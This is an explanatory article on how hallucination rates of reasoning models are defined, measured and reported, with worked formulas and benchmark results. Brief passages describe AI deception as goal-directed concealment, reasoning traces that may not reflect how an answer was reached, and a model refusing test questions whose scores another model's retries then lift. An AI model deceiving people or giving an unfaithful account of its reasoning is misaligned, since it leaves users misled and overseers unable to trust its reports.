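# Hallucination rates in reasoning models that use test-time computation

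## What are reasoning models, and what counts as a hallucination?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Writing this trace takes computation each time the model answers a question, in addition to the computation used to train it. Researchers call this test-time computation and usually measure it by the number of reasoning tokens or answers the model generates. Reasoning models have become very good at mathematics and programming, but like earlier language models, they state falsehoods as fact. These falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

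One question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. The question is closed-book if the model has no search engine or documents to consult. The model can then answer "Oasis", name another band, or abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". Only naming the wrong band is a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the same three categories and treats an error as worse than an abstention. Published hallucination rates differ in how they combine the counts of these three outcomes.

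### Where a model keeps its facts

To answer the Boardwalk question a model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning the facts that its weights store. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nowhere among them is there a readable list of bands and venues. Much of the storage sits in components called MLP layers, which *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as key-value memories. The first half of such a layer holds "key" vectors. Each key responds to some pattern in the text so far and yields a score, *m*. The second half holds "value" vectors, *v*, which carry the factual content. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

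*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ

Many layers contribute, but roughly, words about a first gig and a club called the Boardwalk should raise the scores of keys whose values favour "Oasis" as the next word. A model can store only a limited amount of this knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would give a model with seven billion weights between 1.75 and 3.5 gigabytes of facts.

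The model computes the weighted sum for every input, whether or not its weights hold the fact. Some next word is always the most probable one, and there is no built-in "not found" result. A model can also fail to retrieve a fact that its weights do hold. Calderon and colleagues cite the "reversal curse", in which a model can correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. They call a missing fact an "empty shelf" and an unreachable one a "lost key". A user couldn't tell from the answer which had happened, because either would produce the wrong band's name.

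### How developers build a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in 2024, but *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI did not publish its method. A few months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It starts with an ordinary language model, trained to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and adds two main stages.

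The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, here several thousand examples of long reasoning. Then comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each question the model generates 16 attempts. A program checks every final answer, either by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running it against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning between the designated tags. Each attempt then receives a score relative to its group:

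advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, and the cycle repeats with new questions.

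Nobody tells the model how to reason. DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn this way with R1-Zero, an experimental model that skipped the imitation stage. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its traces grew longer without any reward for length. The word "wait" suddenly became common where the text went back to check an earlier step. But the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with examples to imitate.

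Two details of DeepSeek's training recipe matter for factual questions. In the mathematics and coding stage, the reward depends on the final answer and the format, so a false statement partway through the trace is not penalized if the answer is correct. The questions in this stage also come from fields where a program can check the result, which excludes factual questions such as which band played where. In later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added general material and used other models to score the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

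*What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that published accounts of strong open models still describe the same order, imitation before reinforcement, often with the two stages repeated in a loop. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and afterwards trained a single model to reproduce their output probabilities. Some developers use only one of the stages. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes models trained by reinforcement learning alone and smaller ones that only imitate a stronger model's traces.

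### Longer traces and repeated answers

A trained model can use more computation on a question in two ways. One is to lengthen the trace, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. Many models let the user choose an effort level. DeepSeek-V4 has three, from an immediate answer with no trace to a mode called "Think Max". DeepSeek created these levels by penalising length to different degrees in training. In V4's successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), accuracy and output length both rise steadily with the effort level on tests of reasoning and agent work.

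A cruder method works on the text directly. Muennighoff and colleagues limited how long their model s1-32B could think by inserting the marker that ends the trace. To make the model continue, they suppressed that marker and appended "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop, but after the forced "Wait" it goes through the word again and gets three. On AIME 2024, forced continuation raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, and the gain flattened out at about six extensions. Too many extensions could lead the model into repetitive loops.

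The other way is to generate several answers independently and keep one, chosen by majority vote, an outside test, or a model acting as judge. The result depends a lot on how the answer is chosen. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing among programs that five low-cost reasoning models had written for 100 coding tasks. Running the candidates on the public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Having the same model judge them gave 376, partly because the judging step sometimes returned no usable choice.

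The Boardwalk question has no test to run, so the answers can only be compared with each other. If five attempts name five different bands, the model has good reason to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the simplest version of this comparison, in which the model answers twice and abstains unless the two answers agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than a passed test, since a model can give the same wrong name every time.

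### What counts as a hallucination

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the first people in the field to use the word "hallucination" worked on machine translation and meant translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true, and later writers extended it to falsehood in general. The word now means a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the supplied source does not support.

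That definition requires a reference to check answers against, and the choice of reference can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This might count as a hallucination in a test of summarization but not in a test of general knowledge. They propose that whoever runs a test should name the reference (a document, a database, the real world) and say which source takes priority in a conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and an answer with any false claim is a hallucination.

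A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful to its source if the document given to the model supports it. Suppose a model is asked which band made its debut at the Boardwalk and is given a web page that wrongly names a band other than Oasis. The answer "Oasis" would be factual but unfaithful to the page, while repeating the page's answer would be faithful but false. A good score on summaries therefore does not imply a good score on closed-book questions.

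Reasoning models also raise the question of whether the trace reflects what determined the answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) calls this property "process faithfulness". The trace is generated text and may not record the computation that produced the answer. Readers can check whether the trace and the answer agree, and sometimes they plainly do not. To test whether the trace affected the answer, an experimenter has to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Many providers show users only a summary of the trace, or nothing, so only those providers can run this experiment on their models.

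Errors in arithmetic and logic are harder to classify. A model asked how many years passed between Oasis's first gig and first album might get a date wrong and subtract correctly, or get both dates right and subtract incorrectly. Either way, the user sees a wrong number. Liu and colleagues do not count every wrong answer as a hallucination, and Yu and colleagues record unsupported premises separately from invalid inferences. But usage is not settled. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count the wrong answers "2" and "3" to the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK as hallucinations. The narrower usage seems more helpful because fixing a wrong date requires a better source, while fixing a bad subtraction requires rechecking the working.

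A hallucination also differs from a lie, even when both produce the same false sentence, because deception, as Yu and colleagues define it, requires evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. Repeated falsehoods and self-contradictions are not enough. Proof that the weights hold the right answer is not enough either, since the reversal curse can make a model answer wrongly in that case without any strategy. An investigator would have to vary the model's incentives and check whether its false statements change with them.

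Whether a model should abstain depends partly on its confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is distinct from accuracy, and it does not guarantee that a model will abstain when its confidence is low. A model may correctly assign a 20% probability to "Oasis" and still state the name as fact.

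### Why thinking might reduce falsehoods, and why it might not

Reasoning could reduce hallucination in the lost-keys case, where the weights hold a fact that the question fails to bring out, because a trace gives the model more chances to reach it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning unlocks correct answers even to questions that need no chain of steps. It proposes that the extra tokens allow more computation whatever they contain, and that related facts in the trace lead the model towards the right one. In the key-value picture, a trace that mentions Manchester and the bands of the early 1990s changes which keys respond. A trace also gives the model room to check its work, as in the raspberry example, and to notice that several candidates look equally plausible, which would be a reason to abstain.

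However, a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday or a band's first venue by reasoning. If it doesn't know the fact, thinking longer may only produce a better-argued guess. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained only to predict the next word should hallucinate at a rate no lower than, roughly, the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

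Training a model to solve equations may not fully teach it to search its memory for facts, which is a different task. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) offers weak evidence of this. Adding a plain instruction to think step by step improved recall by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, where three models got worse. Apparently the models were already reasoning as well as they could about mathematics, but not about facts. A false statement early in a trace can also become a premise for everything after it, and training that rewards only correct answers gives the model no reason to abstain.

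These arguments are compatible because they concern different questions. Thinking should help when the fact is stored in the model's weights but hard to retrieve. When the fact is missing, the result depends on whether the model abstains or guesses after failing to find it.

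## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong, and abstained on 52. The other model, o4-mini, is its predecessor according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. It got 24 right and 75 wrong, and abstained on 1. The term "hallucination rate" is used for more than one fraction of these counts.

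### One set of answers, several rates

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions.

| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / (C + W + A) | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate of all questions | W / (C + W + A) | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate among attempts | W / (C + W) | 54% | 76% |
| Error rate among non-correct responses | W / (W + A) | 33% | 99% |
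| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / (C + W + A) | −4 | −51 |

Each of the three error rates divides the number of wrong answers by a different denominator. gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48 questions (22 right plus 26 wrong), and 26/48 is 54%. It did not answer correctly 78 times (26 wrong plus 52 abstentions), and 26/78 is 33%. For o4-mini, these two denominators are 99 and 76. A reader can work out the whole table from any two of the percentages for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

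o4-mini ranks ahead only on accuracy. Someone choosing by accuracy would take the model that gives almost three times as many false answers to get two more correct ones per hundred questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a cleaned-up version of the test. GPT-5 Mini attempted 40% of the questions and got 17% of all questions right, while o4-mini attempted 97% and got 23% right.

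The error rate over all questions measures how often a model states a falsehood across the whole test, but a low rate can come from either knowledge or frequent abstention. The error rate among attempts is more useful to someone who already has an answer and must decide whether to trust it, but it can be almost equal for models that differ greatly in what they know. Haas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 44% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4 in 46%, although Gemini answered 55% of all the questions correctly and Claude, which attempted only about a third of them, answered 19% correctly.

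The error rate among non-correct responses measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge in fields such as law and health, uses this as its "hallucination rate". A model with just 1.7 billion weights has one of the lowest rates on the test, 8%. A small model can do well because it only has to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. The measure can also make a good model look bad. If a model got 95 questions right and 5 wrong and never abstained, its rate would be 100%, although it would mislead its user on only 5 questions out of 100.

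A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a net score of 0, higher than both models in the table. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, describes a more general version that subtracts *p* points for each wrong answer. Net score is the case *p* = 1. At *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right.

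Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right:

F = 2C / (2C + 2W + A)

The F-score is 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if the guess is right, 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini that threshold is about 15%, well below the 50% they give when warning that the F-score rewards guessing. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, adds correct answers and abstentions together in its SimpleQA score. The two models would get 74% and 25%, which is 100% minus the percentage of all questions answered wrongly.

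### The main short-answer tests

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. It was designed as a reading test and supplies about six documents per question, but researchers also use the questions closed-book, without the documents. In the original scoring, a program compares the text of an answer with the reference answer and, for most questions, with alternative names from Wikipedia. The comparison is very literal. Among 100 answers that failed it, Joshi and colleagues found 3 with a faulty reference answer, 3 that were valid but missing from the accepted answers, and 12 that were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". The scoring doesn't distinguish abstentions from errors, so "I don't know" scores zero, as a false answer does. The questions are also too easy for today's models.

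SimpleQA was OpenAI's harder replacement. Wei and colleagues hired people to write questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, such as which US television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). The writer of each question saw four answers to it from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered the question without seeing the writer's answer, and Wei and colleagues discarded it if the two disagreed. This left 4,326 questions. To grade a response, they gave ChatGPT the question, the reference answer and the response, and had it label the response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

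SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers are disputed, change over time or need to be long. Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether models that give factual short answers also give factual long ones. The test is in English, and another group built *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) as a counterpart.

Haas and colleagues, at Google, found that SimpleQA was also repetitive. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and a third of all its answers were dates. They selected 1,000 of its questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed 1,231 questions by allowing only one per source page, 431 as near-duplicates, and 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites. They removed another 637 to balance the topics and types of answer, and 145 after checking for contradictory sources. At several of these steps they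 preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and at the end they removed 73 that were too easy. Average scores hardly changed, because the preference for hard questions offset the cleaning, which had made the test easier. The new test has the same narrow scope as the old one, and it also lacks facts that appear mainly on restricted sites.

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 human-written questions for testing systems that look documents up. Each question takes several steps and requires between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. One asks who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won for best actor. Others have since used FRAMES to test models without documents, including Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective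 for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. A wrong answer on FRAMES doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked a fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 41% right without documents and 73% when Krishna and colleagues gave it every article it needed. About 80% of the remaining errors were on questions involving calculation, tables or a final processing step, such as converting a year to Roman numerals. Krishna and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their figures do not separate false answers from abstentions.

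PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI describes it in one sentence, without giving the number of questions or the grading rules. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) defined the hallucination rate only as "how often the model hallucinated" and gave o4-mini 36% for accuracy and 48% for hallucination. Four months later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defined the rate as how often the model answers incorrectly and gave o4-mini a hallucination rate of 36%, again with 36% accuracy. OpenAI did not explain the 12-point drop. The model version, the prompt, the grader or the formula for the rate might have changed, and outsiders cannot rerun the test to find out.

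### What can distort the figure

Some reference answers are wrong. As a final check on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Half of the 56 were due to faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or reputable sources that contradict each other. Of the rest, 15 were mistakes by the grader and 13 were mistakes by the third person. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty. This hardly matters for a model that gets 75% wrong, but if a model truly erred on only 2% of the questions, the faulty ones could outnumber its real errors.

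The grader is also a language model, and its reliability depends on its instructions. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its decisions and disagreed with two. For FRAMES, Krishna and colleagues found that their model grader agreed with people 96% of the time. To look for problems, Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark each response ten times and read the responses on which its decisions varied most. One problem was that the original instructions required numerical answers to match the reference to the last significant figure. The grader marked one model's response incorrect for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578. When Haas and colleagues gave numerical answers an acceptable range, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

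The revised instructions also change how hedging is graded. A response that offers three possible names without committing to any counts as wrong under the original instructions but as not attempted under the revised ones. This moves the response from W to A, so accuracy stays the same and all three error rates fall.

The wording of the prompt can have a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers gave those two models prompts that did not mention abstaining. That was reasonable for studying how each model changes as it thinks longer, but it means that comparisons between models partly reflect the prompts. GPT-5 mini is apparently the same model as gpt-5-thinking-mini, and at low reasoning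 effort Zhao and colleagues measured the same 22% accuracy on SimpleQA as OpenAI. However, they found that it answered 41% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 26% in OpenAI's test. Their prompt, their grader, their random sample of 800 questions or the effort level may have contributed to the gap.

Access to search changes the results greatly. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on their test when models can use tools, so a SimpleQA score is hard to interpret unless its publisher states whether search was on. A test is saturated when models have nearly solved it, with or without search. A growing share of the few remaining errors are then mistakes in the answer key, and the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Its maintainers can remove the easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026, but this lowers most models' scores even though the models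 haven't changed.

Test questions and answers published on the web can also end up in a model's training text, so a correct answer may show only that the model memorized it. Krishna and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by requiring further reasoning on top of the facts. Another precaution is to keep some questions private, which also lets evaluators compare scores on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points in net score, which suggests that training on the public questions was not inflating the results.

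Finally, the measured rate depends partly on chance. For a rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, 3 points on 1,000 questions and 3.5 points on 800. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a hallucination rate on SimpleQA of 49% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 52% for the October version. A 3-point change would be hard to distinguish from noise with a sample of 800 questions.

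### Hard questions and everyday questions

Test builders prefer hard questions because easy ones do not distinguish between models, but this raises the measured hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 900 routine questions and 100 obscure ones, and gets 1% of the routine ones and 50% of the obscure ones wrong. It makes 59 errors in 1,000 answers, a rate of about 6%. On a test with only the obscure questions, the same model would have a rate of 50%.

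SimpleQA's questions were selected for difficulty, since each was included only if at least one of four earlier answers to it was wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* selects even more strongly for difficulty. Such selection can make even a test that starts from popular topics unrepresentative. For the FACTS Parametric test, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), researchers collected questions that reflected the interests of many users, then kept only those that were difficult for models.

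Hallucination rates can differ greatly between tests and daily use. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 51% of SimpleQA questions wrong without search. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers real conversations, reports that 12.7% of o3's factual claims were incorrect. Besides the difference in difficulty, o3 could browse the web in the conversations, and the 12.7% is a share of claims rather than whole answers. A typical response contained several claims, and 22% of o3's responses had at least one major error.

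A hallucination rate measured on a test depends on the questions, so it does not give the chance that a model's next answer will be false. A student asking about famous battles will probably see a far lower error rate than the model's rate on SimpleQA, while a genealogist asking about minor officials might see one just as high or higher. Test rates are better for comparing models under the same conditions, though the comparison may not hold for a different mix of questions.

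### How researchers measure calibration

None of these rates measures calibration, which is how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answers are right. The simplest way to measure calibration is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer, as a percentage, then group the answers by stated confidence and check what share of each group is right.

Imagine a model that answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence for 40 of them and gets 24 right, which is 60%. It states 50% confidence for the other 60 and also gets 24 right, which is 40%. A well-calibrated model would have got about 36 and 30 right, so this one is overconfident by 30 points in the first group and 10 in the second. Weighting the gaps by the size of the groups gives a single figure, the expected calibration error:

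(40 × 30 + 60 × 10) / 100 = 18 percentage points

In 2024, Wei and colleagues sorted models' SimpleQA answers into 15 groups by stated confidence and measured the accuracy of each group. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it, so all the models were overconfident. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

They also measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and taking the share of responses that gave the most common answer, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. If 70 of the 100 responses name the same television station, the confidence is 70%. By this measure o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was close to calibrated. The method takes a lot of computation, and because Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching their text, two phrasings of one answer could count as different answers and understate the model's confidence.

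Even imperfect confidence estimates can be useful. If the imaginary model answers all 100 questions, it gets 48 right and 52 wrong. If it abstained whenever its confidence was 50%, it would get 24 right and 16 wrong and abstain on 60. The share of all questions it answered wrongly would fall from 52% to 16%, and its net score would rise from −4 to +8. But its accuracy would halve, and 40% of its remaining answers would be wrong even though it stated 90% confidence in each.

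## How often do today's reasoning models state falsehoods?

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led AA-Omniscience, the main public test of closed-book knowledge, and gave false answers to about 12 of every 100 questions. When the test began in November 2025, the leading model gave false answers to about 31 in 100, and the questions were easier on average. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the test on new models as they come out. Developers also publish factuality results for their own models, but they have changed their tests over time, so their figures do not form a single series.

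### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the poor ones, whereas people wrote the questions for SimpleQA. One draft question was about which error "is thrown in the example of super.prop", which makes no sense without the manual. The system rewrote it as a question about which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop.

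Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough. As with SimpleQA, users asking everyday questions would probably see far fewer errors.

The models answer without documents or a search engine. They are told to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, so a model that guesses is going against its instructions. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. It grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "28.0" is incorrect, "25" is partly correct, and saying that one would have to look it up counts as not attempted. The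 hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses that are incorrect, so a partly correct answer lowers it just as an abstention does.

The grading instructions are not entirely consistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28. Neither answer counts as wrong, so the inconsistency affects accuracy more than the number of hallucinations. The instructions can also be strict, with "1.5" graded incorrect if the question asks for a full version number and the answer is 1.5.0.

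Jackson and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 also wrote and filtered the questions, so their wording might favour models of the same family.

### The first results

At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes all the others as more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

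The table shows four of the models. The figures marked with an asterisk are derived from the published ones.

| Model, November 2025 | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31%* | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39%* | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49%* | 81% | −10* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22%* | 26% | −6* |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more false answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still got more questions wrong than right because it lacked the knowledge to answer most of them.

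The ranking also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Among models with published weights, larger ones got more questions right but were not consistently less prone to guessing.

By late April 2026, the best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had risen from 4.8 to 33. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview held first place, although GPT-5.5 was more accurate. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had a net score of 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 86%. Gemini's accuracy was at most 56%, because that was the third-highest figure on the leaderboard. It therefore got no more than about 23% wrong, and its hallucination rate was at most about 52%.

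Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models became able to answer many more of the questions correctly, but when they could not, they were just as likely to guess. The news site Aigazine reports a hallucination rate of 89% for GPT-5.4, which came between them. GPT-5.1 was an exception, with a rate that must have been below about 64%, because its net score was above zero and its accuracy was no higher than 39%. Other developers had released models with much lower rates. The lowest in April was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

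### Where things stand in December 2026

Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions in October 2026, which made version 1.1 harder than the original. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 20, for a net score of 20. Without 20 of the questions it got right, it has 30 right and 30 wrong out of 80, for a net score of 0. Its hallucination rate stays at 60%, because that figure excludes correct answers. Net scores from before and after October are therefore not comparable, although a much higher score on the harder set points to real improvement.

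On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The model has the best net score because it misses so few questions, but when it does miss one, it still gives a false answer more often than not.

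Fable 5.2's scores are labeled "Default Fallback". *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when the earlier Fable 5 refused a test question because of Anthropic's protective policies, testers could have Claude Opus 4.8 retry it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93% with this fallback and 56% when refusals counted as failures. If the label means the same for Fable 5.2, a second model may have contributed to its 79% score, perhaps mostly on scientific questions.

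Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, each got at most about 4% of all questions wrong. Their accuracy can be no more than about 65%, because with a 4% hallucination rate, a higher accuracy would put their net scores above 64. That is the third-highest net score, and Fable 5.2 holds all of the top three at different effort levels. Argon therefore gets at least 14 fewer questions in every hundred right than Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, but it gives at most a third as many false answers.

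Whether Fable 5.2 or Argon is more useful depends on how much harm a false answer does. With a penalty of *p* points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12*p*. If Argon's accuracy is the full 65%, it gets about 1.4% wrong and scores 65 − 1.4*p*, which is higher than Fable 5.2's score when *p* exceeds about 1.3. If Argon's accuracy is only 40%, it scores higher when *p* exceeds about 4.

Fable 5.2 therefore suits people who can easily check an answer, such as a programmer who can run a line of code to see whether it produces an error. Argon is better for people who will act on an answer without checking it. It may also work well in a system that runs a web search whenever the model abstains. Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious models with limited knowledge for such systems, since a model that can identify questions it can't answer can pass them on to the search.

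The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Its weights can hold less than a gigabyte of facts, so it presumably knows very few of the answers. If it got 5 questions in 100 right, a rate of 8% would mean that it got about 8 of the other 95 wrong and abstained on nearly all the rest. Its net score would then be about −3.

### What developers report about their own models

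With each major model, developers publish a system card that describes how they tested the model's safety. OpenAI's cards since GPT-5 include tests based on ChatGPT conversations. The questions in these tests are mostly easier than those in AA-Omniscience, and the answers are longer.

*OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (CCStartup, 2025) reports that, in August 2025, 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and that GPT-5 gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error. These figures are for GPT-5 answering without a reasoning trace. The 9.6% is a share of claims, and most responses make several, so it does not support CCStartup's interpretation that roughly one response in ten could contain a hallucination.

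The card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, compares three reasoning models on prompts that resemble real conversations. Aigazine reports the results, which came from an AI grader with web access:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Since 0.8% of claims are false but 5.8% of responses contain a false claim, the average response must contain at least seven claims. A reader who trusts a whole response is therefore much more likely to accept a falsehood than the rate per claim suggests. GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5, so half of the later fall from 8.8% to 5.8% of responses only brought the rate back to GPT-5's level.

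In 2026 OpenAI reported results from a different test, which uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the largest version, Sol, made errors slightly less often than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

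OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial" improvement over Sol, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. The test uses conversations in which an older model made a mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use. The selection probably also favours newer models, because nobody selected conversations for the new model's mistakes.

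OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its Astra launch post twice within about a day, according to archived copies examined in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). The post first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Later that afternoon it gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening it was back to 4.2% and 12.2%. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first version and about a fifth in the second.

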